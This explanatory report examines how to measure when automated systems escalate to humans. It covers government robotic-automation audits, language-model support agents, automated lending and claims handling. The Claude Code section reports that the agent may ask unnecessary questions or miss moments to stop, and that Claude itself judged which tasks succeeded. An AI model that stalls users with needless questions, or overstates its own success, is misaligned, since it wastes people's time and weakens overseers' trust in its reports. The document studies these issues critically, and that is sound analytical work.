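The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) reported 14 robots in production that saved 13,644 hours a year. HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) found only seven in use, saving about 1,015 hours. HUD's software could store activity logs centrally, but officials and their contractor didn't know that it wasn't doing so. HUD therefore had no records for calculating error rates or counting failed runs. The office in charge also didn't know that at least two robots weren't working. The auditors learned that one robot was producing inaccurate results from the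 staff who used it, who were considering going back to manual work.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the federal government, had 119 active software robots in December 2022. Its policy required the people who ran them to review activity logs every week for logic and processing errors. According to GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), these reviews never took place because GSA hadn't given those people access to the logs. GSA also didn't do the annual reviews or automatic monitoring that its policy required, and in February 2023 it removed all three requirements. The auditors warned that a faulty robot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. GSA OIG lists four of its seven recommendations as open, including one to reassess the monitoring.

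Even complete logs would not have been enough to count silent failures. The log for the misread invoice would record a successful login, an amount within the permitted difference and a completed payment. To find such errors, someone has to compare a sample of processed invoices with the originals.

### Language models that operate office software

A language model can replace the script. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, trained a model on records of how support staff at the company T-Tech used its software. The model proposes the next action, such as filling in a field or sending a message. A second model scores actions that affect the customer, and the system carries them out only if they score above a threshold. Otherwise a person takes over, and the model later resumes where that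 person left off, so an escalation can cover one step instead of the whole case.

The system completed 45% of sessions without staff, but that figure includes sessions in which the customer didn't reply before a time limit, so it may include people who gave up. In a test with about 15,000 customers per group, average staff time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds. Staff who graded the results blind found no significant difference in correctness between the system's sessions and those handled by people. Because people judged the results, this is much better evidence than a robot's success rate, but it doesn't show which errors an escalation would have prevented.

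Borovkov and colleagues also looked at why staff rejected the model's suggestions during an earlier trial stage. In 37.2% of rejections, the reason was a personal preference or an optional step, so an operator who treated every rejection as an exception would overcount exceptions.

### Why a steady escalation rate proves little

The *Agentic Enterprise Index* (August 2026), from the business software company Salesforce, gives figures on a much larger scale. It covers businesses that used Salesforce's AI agents from February 2025 to April 2026. The agents escalated 32% of customer-service chats, and this rate held steady while the number of chats they handled grew 170-fold. Salesforce also says the agents solved seven in ten chats without human help. This is close to the 68% they didn't escalate, so "solved" may mean only that no person joined the chat.

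The steady rate doesn't prove that agents can scale "without degrading the customer experience", although Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index Second Edition*, a companion page, treats it as proof. In the invented example below, recall falls sharply while the escalation rate and precision stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1,000 | 170,000 |
| Escalated | 320 (32%) | 54,400 (32%) |
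| Exceptions | 200 (20%) | 51,000 (30%) |
| Exceptions escalated | 160 | 27,200 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 80% | 53% |
| Missed exceptions | 40 | 23,800 |

Recall falls because the chats get harder and the agents don't escalate more of them. The work in Salesforce's data did change, as the average number of skills per agent rose from two to six during 2025. The agents could also have improved while the rate stayed steady, if they were handling harder chats well. Even if recall had stayed at 80% on the same mix of chats, 170 times as many chats would have raised the number of missed exceptions from 40 to 6,800.

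Salesforce also included only businesses that had agents in production in every month of the period, so a business that switched its agents off after a run of bad answers would not appear. According to the companion page, it was the share of sessions handled by agents that grew 170-fold, not the number of chats. If so, agents handled less than 0.6% of sessions at the start, and the early escalation rate may come from a small and unusually easy selection of sessions.

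### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to study when the agent stops and when people stop it. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but cautions that it "may not be stopping at the right moments" and may ask unnecessary questions.

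An agent that asks the user twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones could still ask far too rarely. Suppose 10 of every 100 simple tasks and 50 of every 100 complex tasks need a decision from the user. If the agent asks on 10 simple tasks and 20 complex ones, its recall on the complex tasks is at most 40%.

Claude Code's reasons for stopping are also mixed. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and seek approval before acting (11%). The missing credentials resemble a robot's failed login, and the vague requests resemble the gaps planted in HiL-Bench. Offering a choice between approaches was worth the user's time only if the user cared which one the agent took.

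People changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns among new users to 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving each step. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction.

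User interruptions may help show where an agent failed to escalate. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, so the agent perhaps should have asked. Others were unrelated to escalation, such as the 17% in which Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. But users interrupt only when they notice a problem, and someone who has approved everything in advance may not be watching. Interruptions could fall because the agent is working better or because users are paying less attention.

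Anthropic's figures for its own staff are more informative because they include success rates. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and all these data predate the current models.

### Production studies that check results

Newer studies of customer support measure more of what happens after an agent decides whether to escalate. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tracked both the share of requests resolved without staff and customer satisfaction with the AI at Nubank, a financial company with over 100 million users. They note that a company can usually raise satisfaction by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to staff. Their card-delivery agent improved on both measures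 over earlier versions, by 29 and 37 percentage points, so passing more cases to staff can't explain the higher satisfaction. But a customer who believes a wrong answer may still report being satisfied.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in August 2024. Human supervisors watched an AI agent handle 11,069 standard customer chats. Monitoring software escalated a chat when the agent reached its technical limits or the customer became frustrated, and supervisors could also take over on their own initiative. The researchers separately compared the chats escalated by software and those taken over by choice with similar chats that people had handled from the start.

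| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Rating out of five | Repeat contact within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated for a technical limit | 44.1% | +19% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Software escalated for frustration | 8.6% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Supervisor took over first | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |
| Nobody escalated | 35.0% | −65% | −0.86 | no significant change |

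The supervisors' takeovers, which made up 1,362 of the 7,195 escalations, give a rough check on the monitoring software. If all of them were necessary and the software would never have escalated those chats, its recall was at most 81%. But it may have been about to escalate some of them. Precision and recall don't distinguish late escalations from missed ones, but the difference matters to customers. The software tended to escalate for frustration late in a chat, and these chats had the worst ratings.

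In the chats that nobody escalated, customers came back about as often as they did after talking to a person, so the agent seems to have solved their problems about as well. But they rated these chats much lower, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agent's style of communication. An operator who defines exceptions by unsolved problems would therefore find few extra misses here, but could find many by counting unhappy customers instead.

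T-Tech has published the most complete recent evidence. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test of a language-model agent against the scripted bot it replaced, which answered questions about a referral programme. With about 17,500 conversations per group, the agent closed 80.8% without staff, compared with 63.3% for the bot. Because a closed conversation isn't necessarily a resolved one, the researchers also measured repeat contact within 48 hours, which was 28.9% with the agent and 34.1% with the bot.

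Experts then reviewed random samples without knowing which system had answered. They found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's interactions, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, the new agent's critical error rate was 0.7%. After launch, reviewers found some error in 12.07% of 13,615 consultations, while weekly automation rates ranged from 84% to 88%. The increase from 9.3% to 12.07% doesn't establish that quality fell, because the earlier comparison covered only 747 interactions and the mix of conversations may have changed.

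These results come close to a measure of recall. Of every 1,000 conversations, the agent closed 808 alone and passed 192 to a person. If the error rates from the test also apply to those 808, the agent missed about six exceptions, counting only critical errors, or about 75, counting any error. The study doesn't report how many of the 192 needed a person. If 77 did, recall would be 93% by the narrow definition and 51% by the broad one.

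*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports both precision and recall for an agent that questions customers and directs them to the right team. Both were above 90% for handing customers to staff. However, the tests included synthetic scenarios, so the result may not hold for live customers.

### What data would complete these figures

Salesforce's customers could calculate precision if the staff who receive escalated chats marked which ones had needed a person. To estimate recall, they would also need to audit a random sample of the chats that AI agents closed on their own. Repeating both checks every quarter would show whether quality had held steady as volume grew.

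For Claude Code, reviewers would have to assess individual decisions, because one session can contain many points where the agent might ask a question. They would need a random sample of the questions it asked and another of the points where it continued without asking. Anthropic's researchers can't read the sessions for privacy reasons, so they would need volunteers or ratings from users. Reviewers should see only the information the agent had at the time. Otherwise they may count every later failure as a missed question, even when the agent had no reason to ask at that point.

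## What does automated lending show?

Lenders can check a decision against whether the borrower repays, a reference standard that most offices lack. But they see repayment only on the loans they make, often a year or more after the decision.

A typical lending system uses two cut-offs on a credit score and refers the applications in between to an underwriter, an employee who judges credit risk.

### How Desktop Underwriter sorts mortgages

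Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, provides the most widely used program for assessing US mortgage applications, Desktop Underwriter (DU). The lender enters an application, and DU estimates the probability that the borrower will fall seriously behind on payments, using factors such as credit history, savings and debt relative to income. DU also checks whether the loan meets Fannie Mae's rules, then returns one of four main results.

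| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Approve/Eligible | The risk is acceptable and the loan meets the rules |
| Approve/Ineligible | The risk is acceptable, but the loan breaks a rule, such as the maximum size |
| Refer with Caution | DU does not recommend approval on the risk |
| Out of Scope | DU can't assess this kind of loan |

None of these is a decline. After a "Refer with Caution", an underwriter can sometimes assess the application from the beginning, which is called manual underwriting. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* gives the example of a credit report with serious errors. The lender should have the report corrected and run DU again, but an underwriter may take over if there isn't time for that or if unusual circumstances explain the bad credit history. Manual underwriting is also limited to the types of loan for which Fannie Mae accepts it.

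An approval from DU isn't final either, because Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) makes the lender fully responsible for judging the risk of each loan. People therefore decide both the applications DU recommends and those it refers, so researchers can compare the two groups. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 that had gone through DU or one of two similar programs (*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, 2024). Lenders denied about 7% of the applications that the programs recommended and about 60% of the rest.

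If the programs withheld a recommendation from 50 of every 1,000 applications, lenders would deny 30 of those 50 and about 67 of the other 950. If every denial counted as an exception, the programs would have 60% precision but only 31% recall.

That recall figure isn't a fair measure of the programs, though. As Bhutta and colleagues explain, a lender may reject a recommended loan because it couldn't verify the applicant's income or because the house was worth less than expected. DU can't flag a low valuation before anyone has valued the house. Some lenders also apply stricter standards than the programs' own. A fair estimate of recall would leave out denials based on later information and separately count those based on the lender's own standards.

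### What Upstart's automation rate counts

Upstart is a US company whose AI models assess applicants for loans that banks and investors fund. According to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, 91% of its loans in the second quarter of 2026 were fully automated, compared with 92% a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* gives 91% for the third quarter of 2025. Upstart says it increased the share over the years while keeping fraud very low.

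Upstart's published figure of 91% is the share of loans made on its platform that needed no work by Upstart's staff, so the remaining 9% is not the share of applications that it escalates. Of every 1,000 genuine requests for a rate in the second quarter of 2026, about 197 became loans. About 179 of these loans needed no work by staff, and 18 needed some. The other 803 requests include those from applicants who were rejected, turned down the offer or gave up. If Upstart's staff had reviewed half of those 803, the published figure would still be 91%.

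The definition also counts only work by Upstart's own staff. For car loans and home-equity credit, it covers work only up to approval, before the money is paid out. Human work can grow quickly even when the percentage barely changes. The number of loans rose by 50% in a year, so the number that needed a person rose from roughly 30,000 to 50,000 a quarter.

The percentage also doesn't show whether people saw the right cases. Upstart's models check income and identity as well as credit risk, so a person may step in for a reason unrelated to credit risk, such as an unreadable payslip. Only a random audit that includes rejections could find the cases that the models should have referred to a person.

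### When a model misjudges the economy

Upstart forecasts below-target returns on the personal loans it made in five of the 12 quarters from spring 2023 to early 2026. These were the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2024, and the last quarter of 2024. Investing the same amount in each of the 12 quarters' loans should still earn about the targeted 10.8% a year.

The company's explanation is that repayment also depends on things its models don't predict, such as the state of the economy. In 2023 it introduced an index of how much economic conditions add to the risk of a loan. The index was about 1.50 in June 2026, meaning that conditions raised the risk about 50% above the baseline. Upstart attributes the return to target to more cautious lending, a steadier economy and better models.

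This kind of error is hard to catch by escalating individual cases. If 6% of borrowers default when the model predicted 4%, each application may have looked ordinary. An underwriter with the same file and the same view of the economy would probably have approved it too.

A lender can also become more cautious without referring more cases to humans. Upstart's chief executive said its models reacted to economic signals in the third quarter of 2025 by "moderately reducing approvals and increasing interest rates" (quoted in Barchart's *5 insightful analyst questions from Upstart's Q3 earnings call*). The automated share of loans that quarter was 91%, only one percentage point lower than the previous quarter.

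### What repayment can't show

A lender can check whether the default rate in each group of loans matches the predicted rate, but a single default doesn't prove that the system should have escalated that application. If a lender makes 100 loans, each with a 5% risk of default, and charges enough interest to cover that risk, about five borrowers will default even if every decision was right.

To find exceptions by comparison, the lender also has to know what an underwriter would have decided. Underwriters could review a random sample of automatically approved applications without being told that the system had approved them, and the lender would make the loans even if the underwriters would have refused them. If the loans they would have refused default no more often than the others, sending those applications to a person would not have helped.

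Declined applicants leave no repayment record, so lenders use reject inference to estimate how they would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants with similar scores, and 300 of those approved default. The simplest form of reject inference assumes that people with similar scores repay alike, so it gives the 4,000 declined applicants the same 5% default rate. Doctors make the same assumption when they correct for patients who never had a biopsy.

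Underwriters often decline people for reasons the score doesn't include, such as an implausible explanation for a missed payment. A lender that suspects this can raise its estimate of the default rate among declined applicants, for example to 15% by assuming that they would default three times as often as approved applicants. But the lender can't tell from its records whether the multiplier should be three or one. Without any assumption about declined applicants, the default rate for all 10,000 could be anywhere from 3% to 43%.

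Whether declining the 4,000 applicants saved the lender money depends on the default rate assumed for them. If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $3,000, the lender breaks even at a default rate of about 9%. At 5%, declining them cost the lender $540,000 in lost profit, while at 15% it saved $780,000. Some lenders buy records of how declined applicants repaid loans from other companies. These are real outcomes, but they cover only people who found another lender, perhaps on different terms.

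### Lending to some declined applicants at random

A lender can replace the assumption with evidence by approving some declined applicants at random. In this example, it could lend to 400 of the 4,000. If 60 defaulted, the estimated default rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 19%. The whole interval is above the break-even rate, so the lender would know that declining this group was right on average.

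The lender would lose about $78,000 on the experiment and have to wait for the loans' outcomes. The experiment could still miss a smaller group of good applicants, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories. To find them, the lender would need to randomly approve enough applicants from that group.

Lenders can lower the cost by choosing more applicants from just below the cut-off and weighting the results, as in an audit. Smaller loans would also limit losses, but someone who repays $500 might not be able to repay $5,000. Borrowers can be harmed too, since a default can damage their credit record for years. A lender should therefore leave out people who clearly can't afford the loan, though the results will then provide no evidence about that group.

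Upstart keeps some loans on its own books for research, partly to test its models on newer products. In June 2026 these made up 51% of the roughly $1.06 billion in loans it held. For loans like these to show how declined applicants would behave, the lender must make some of them to randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise decline.

### Do underwriters do better on difficult loans?

Lenders usually refer complicated or risky applications to people. The best evidence on this practice, a randomised experiment in car lending, suggests that people may be worse than software at underwriting these loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that loans underwritten by software earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than those underwritten by people. For example, if 10% of the human-underwritten loans had defaulted, about 9.3% of the software-underwritten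 loans would have.

According to an earlier version of the paper by Jansen and colleagues, the lender randomly assigned 140,000 applications to one of two methods, so the two groups were alike on average. This avoids much of the selective labels problem. Researchers still can't tell how any one rejected applicant would have repaid, but they can compare the loans that each method produced.

People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the ones underwritten by people performed sharply worse, while the performance of those underwritten by software stayed fairly stable. By the comparison definition, many complex loans were therefore not exceptions. But the gap was widest at cut-offs where the underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's, so better incentives might have narrowed it. These results are also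 averages, so a person might still have judged some individual loans better.

The software's advantage may depend on a stable economy. Khoei studied why lenders keep human underwriters, using records of US car loans from before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Lenders mostly automated loans just above certain credit-score cut-offs and used human underwriters more often just below them. Automated loans did better before the pandemic, but human-underwritten loans did better after it began. The comparison wasn't randomised, and pandemic relief may have affected the two groups differently. Still, the finding supports keeping some underwriters practised for times when past data are a poor guide.

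People can also help when they know something the model doesn't. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment with 428 companies that supply goods to other businesses on credit. All received a computer-generated credit limit for each customer. Half, chosen at random, also got a slider for adjusting the limit and an instruction to use their expertise and private information. The companies with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the other companies did.

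Customers' later payments and credit scores improved more at the companies with the slider. The improvement in credit risk came only from very opaque customers, private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other customers, human adjustments made no detectable difference to credit risk on average, and where suppliers were competing for a customer, the adjustments worsened credit risk. But these suppliers also won more orders, so they may have accepted the risk on purpose. A lender that judged its staff only by missed payments would count such decisions as mistakes. Costello was on the advisory board of the company that supplied the scores.

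*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a newer study of small-business lending, suggests the same. It examined loans at a financial technology company where loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more "soft" information, which is hard to reduce to numbers, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. The officers weren't assigned at random to use soft information, so the loans where they used more of it may have differed in other ways.

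Together, these studies suggest referring applications to an underwriter when the underwriter is likely to know or find out something useful. An application's complexity alone doesn't indicate this. Although a model lacks a supplier's private knowledge of a customer, it can detect when the customer's file is nearly empty.

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations. A lender therefore has some control over the reviewer's error rate in the cost rule, and lowering that rate gives it reason to refer more cases.

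### What overrides can reveal

Banks call a decision that goes against the score an override. In a high-side override, the lender denies an application that the system would approve. In a low-side override, the lender approves one that the system would not. In the mortgage data from Bhutta and colleagues, the high-side rate was about 7% and the low-side rate about 40%.

A rising override rate can mean that the model is getting worse, for instance because applicants have changed. It can also mean that the bank has tightened its policy, or that staff are approving weak loans to meet a sales target. Recording a reason for every override helps separate these causes, although staff may pick whichever reason is easiest to defend.

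Repayment provides a better check on low-side overrides, where staff approve applicants who scored below the cut-off. If these loans default no more often than loans just above the cut-off, staff are finding good borrowers whom the model scored too low. If they default far more often, staff are probably making the decisions worse. High-side overrides, where staff reject applicants who scored above the cut-off, have no repayment record. To find out whether staff were right, the bank would have to make a random sample of these loans anyway.

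US regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how they performed. It said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, was often a sign that the model needed work. A low override rate isn't necessarily a good sign, since staff may have stopped questioning the score.

Staff can also avoid an override by changing what they enter. *Rise of the Machines* cites earlier research showing that loan officers have an incentive to manipulate information to get applications approved. If an officer raises the stated income until the system approves the application, the bank's records show an ordinary approval. According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022), DU warns lenders about an unusually high number of resubmissions to guard against this, but the warning doesn't change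 its recommendation. Banks should therefore monitor repeated submissions as well as overrides.

Overrides can differ by race even when the program doesn't consider it. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders denied Black applicants about two percentage points more often than White applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about one point more often, after accounting for the programs' recommendations, credit scores, debts and other factors. The gaps appeared in both high-side and low-side overrides. The researchers attribute at least part of them to risks missing from their data, since the gaps were close to zero at the least strict lenders. A bank that finds such a gap in its own overrides needs to read the applicants' files before it can say what caused it.

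### When a human decision counts as one

Under EU data protection law, it also matters whether the person really decided, because the law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

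A lender therefore can't assume that a human decided an application just because an employee handled it. If staff refuse nearly everyone with a low score without looking further, the lender may record thousands of escalations that the law could treat as automated decisions. Frequent agreement with the score doesn't prove that staff are doing this, because the score may usually be right. The lender can check whether staff had the time, information and authority to disagree, and whether they ever did. US mortgage lenders, which EU law doesn't cover, often disagreed, approving about 40% of the applications that the programs did not recommend.

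## What does automated claims handling show?

A claim is a request for payment under an insurance policy or a public benefit scheme. Software checks whether the claimant is covered, the documents are complete and the amount looks normal. It then pays the claim, denies it or refers it to an adjuster, an employee who investigates and decides. Health insurers run similar checks when a doctor asks them to approve treatment in advance, a process called prior authorisation.

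Payers look for wrong payments because they lose money on them, but a wrong denial saves them money and usually surfaces only if the claimant suspects a mistake, finds out how to appeal and meets the deadline. The threshold for escalation also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a treatment costs $2,000 and a review costs $50. If the patient's loss is counted, the cost rule lets software deny the treatment alone only when the denial is at least 97.5% likely to be right. An insurer that counted only its own money would gain from an uncontested wrong denial, so under the same rule it would never send one to a person.

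Some insurers publish the share of claims they automate. Lemonade, a US company that insures homes and pets, has told investors that its software settles more than half of its claims without human involvement. This self-reported figure, like any automation rate, doesn't measure accuracy.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The fullest public record of an automated system not escalating cases to humans comes from unemployment benefits in Michigan. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) searched for people who had claimed benefits while earning wages, and it could issue fraud findings against them without human review.

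In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS handled suspected fraud. When an employer's records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It automatically found claimants guilty of fraud if they didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the program demanded repayment and a penalty, and could then seize tax refunds. The state then took money from wages.

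Silence was weak evidence of fraud, because many of these people had stopped claiming and no longer checked for messages. One plaintiff said her questionnaires went to an address she had left. A consulting firm had advised the state that MiDAS should only recommend decisions and that an examiner should review each one. But under that plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the program, which would have made agreeing easier.

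The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the state's later review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

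The difference between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the agency didn't choose the cases they saw at random. The table also leaves out people the investigators cleared, since those cases never became fraud findings. Among the cases in the table, escalation recall was about 22%, because 9,900 of the 44,100 wrong findings had gone to a person. If investigators had also cleared 24,000 wrongly flagged people, recall would still have been only about 50%.

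Wage averaging may explain why investigators got so many cases wrong. According to an interim count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the whole quarter in 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement. Someone who was out of work for eight weeks and then earned $6,500 in the remaining five would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Staff could also decide cases using the same decision rules as MiDAS, and sending a case to a person does little good if that person has to apply the rule that caused the error.

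The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. The agency said that in most reversals, the person had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may therefore have correctly identified many overpayments but wrongly labeled them fraud, which carried a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. An audit that checked only whether the person owed money would have found far fewer errors.

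News reports often give a higher error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 automated cases (Associated Press, 2017). If the final 40,195 cases include those, the state reversed only about 75% of the rest, so the early cases weren't representative.

MiDAS is also a rare case where people who appealed can be compared with people who didn't. Appeals resolved about 7% of the fraud findings. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to a state audit, appeals upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they considered. The later review upheld about 30% of the findings that nobody had appealed. The two figures come from different procedures and don't cover exactly the same period, but they suggest that people who appealed had stronger cases than average. They also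 show that most of those who didn't appeal had been wrongly accused too.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and the state later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

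### Audits of US veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a safer design for some payments to the families of veterans who died because of their military service. Its software can grant a claim on its own but can't deny one. If it can't grant a claim, it passes the claim to staff.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 claims that the software granted in the year to August 2024. Nine had payment errors. After weighting, the estimated error rate was about 5%, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5% to 8.8%. The auditors reported an error rate of "at least 2 percent" and at least $2.7 million in improper payments, although their central estimate of those payments was $6.7 million. The interval is wide because they sampled 80 cases from about 1,000 deaths linked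 to high blood pressure and 80 from about 7,500 other deaths, so each error in the second group represented about 94 decisions.

Some of these errors were payments for deaths unrelated to military service. Others were wrong start dates or failures to add money for a carer, so software that can only approve claims can still underpay someone.

Almost every decision or letter also had a legal or procedural defect, such as leaving out findings in the claimant's favour. The error rate is therefore about 5% if only payment errors count and nearly 100% if these defects count too. The benefits office replied that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements, but it is changing the letters and moving to new software.

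The office's own checks were unlikely to find these defects. The checklist for automated claims mainly covered whether the software had read the data correctly and followed its rules, not whether the rules produced a lawful letter. In April 2020, an analyst reported incomplete lists of evidence. The office closed the report that month, and auditors found similar errors in decisions from autumn 2025. The office argued that checklists for manual claims are meant to catch variation between people, which software doesn't have. That justifies a different checklist but not a weaker one, because a faulty rule repeats the same error in every case it covers.

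The audit doesn't report escalation recall or precision. It excluded the claims that the software sent to staff, so it doesn't show how many of them the software could have granted correctly.

An earlier VA project sent every claim to a person and still produced many wrong decisions. Software collected blood pressure readings into a summary sheet, which staff used to decide whether to raise a veteran's payments. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found errors in 16 of 60 decisions, or 27%. The sheets missed some readings and got others wrong, but the auditors mainly blamed the project's instructions to staff, which differed from the official manual.

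VA's internal review had reported 100% accuracy for summary sheets that the auditors found deficient. A contractor later found deficiencies on every sheet it examined. VA's ordinary quality checks had covered only three of the project's 183 decisions and found no errors. If 27% of decisions were wrong, three randomly chosen decisions would all be correct about 39% of the time, so finding no errors in three was very weak evidence of accuracy. The project was at an early stage, and VA has since improved its checks enough for the VA Office of Inspector General to close its recommendation about them in September 2025.

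A third audit, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026), examined cases where staff overruled the software. Auditors sampled 244 of about 50,800 overrides from six months in 2024. They found no unwarranted overrides among the 46 from three categories. In the other two categories, staff had ordered repeat medical examinations despite a warning or rated the same symptoms twice. About 20% of these overrides were unwarranted, and another 18% were warranted but lacked a valid explanation.

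Across all five categories, about 90% of staff overrides were therefore correct. The overrides could have shown VA where its software needed work, but by July 2020 VA no longer required its quality teams to review them. The audit didn't cover warnings that staff followed but should have overruled.

VA reports a claims accuracy of 94.02%, according to MeriTalk. VA completed about 3 million claims in the 2025 financial year, so 8,000 wrong decisions would lower an average across all of them by less than 0.3 percentage points.

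### How much can appeals tell us?

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. They must report how many prior authorisation requests they deny and what happens on appeal. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

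These figures put only very loose limits on the share of denials that were wrong. Suppose every appeal was decided correctly. If every unappealed denial was correct, the only wrong ones were those overturned on appeal (80.7% of the 11.5% appealed), or 9.3% of all denials. If every unappealed denial was wrong, the only correct ones were those upheld on appeal, or 2.2% of all denials. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%. The same calculation works for other KFF figures.

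| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |

At the lowest possible error rate, Medicare Advantage plans together would still make about 380,000 wrong denials a year. But this lower limit depends on what counts as an error. KFF points out that an appeal may succeed only because the first request lacked a document. The denial may then have been reasonable given the information the insurer had, even though the patient needed the treatment.

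Appealed denials aren't a random sample of all denials. A doctor is more likely to appeal when the evidence is strong, the treatment is expensive or the practice has staff to handle the paperwork. Some patients are too ill to appeal, and others pay for the treatment themselves or go without it. A Medicare Advantage plan may also have an incentive to reverse its own denial on appeal, because if it upholds the denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer.

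A random audit of the denials that nobody appealed would narrow the range quickly. If reviewers checked 400 of them and found 80 wrong, the estimated error rate among all denials would be about 27%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 31%.

Since March 2026, a wider group of US health insurers has had to publish figures on prior authorisation. KFF analysed the first year's data, for 2025, in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people with low incomes) and 43% in the federally run insurance marketplaces. The drop from 80.7% to 67% for Medicare Advantage may not be a trend, because the new figure covers only standard (non-urgent) requests at six large insurers.

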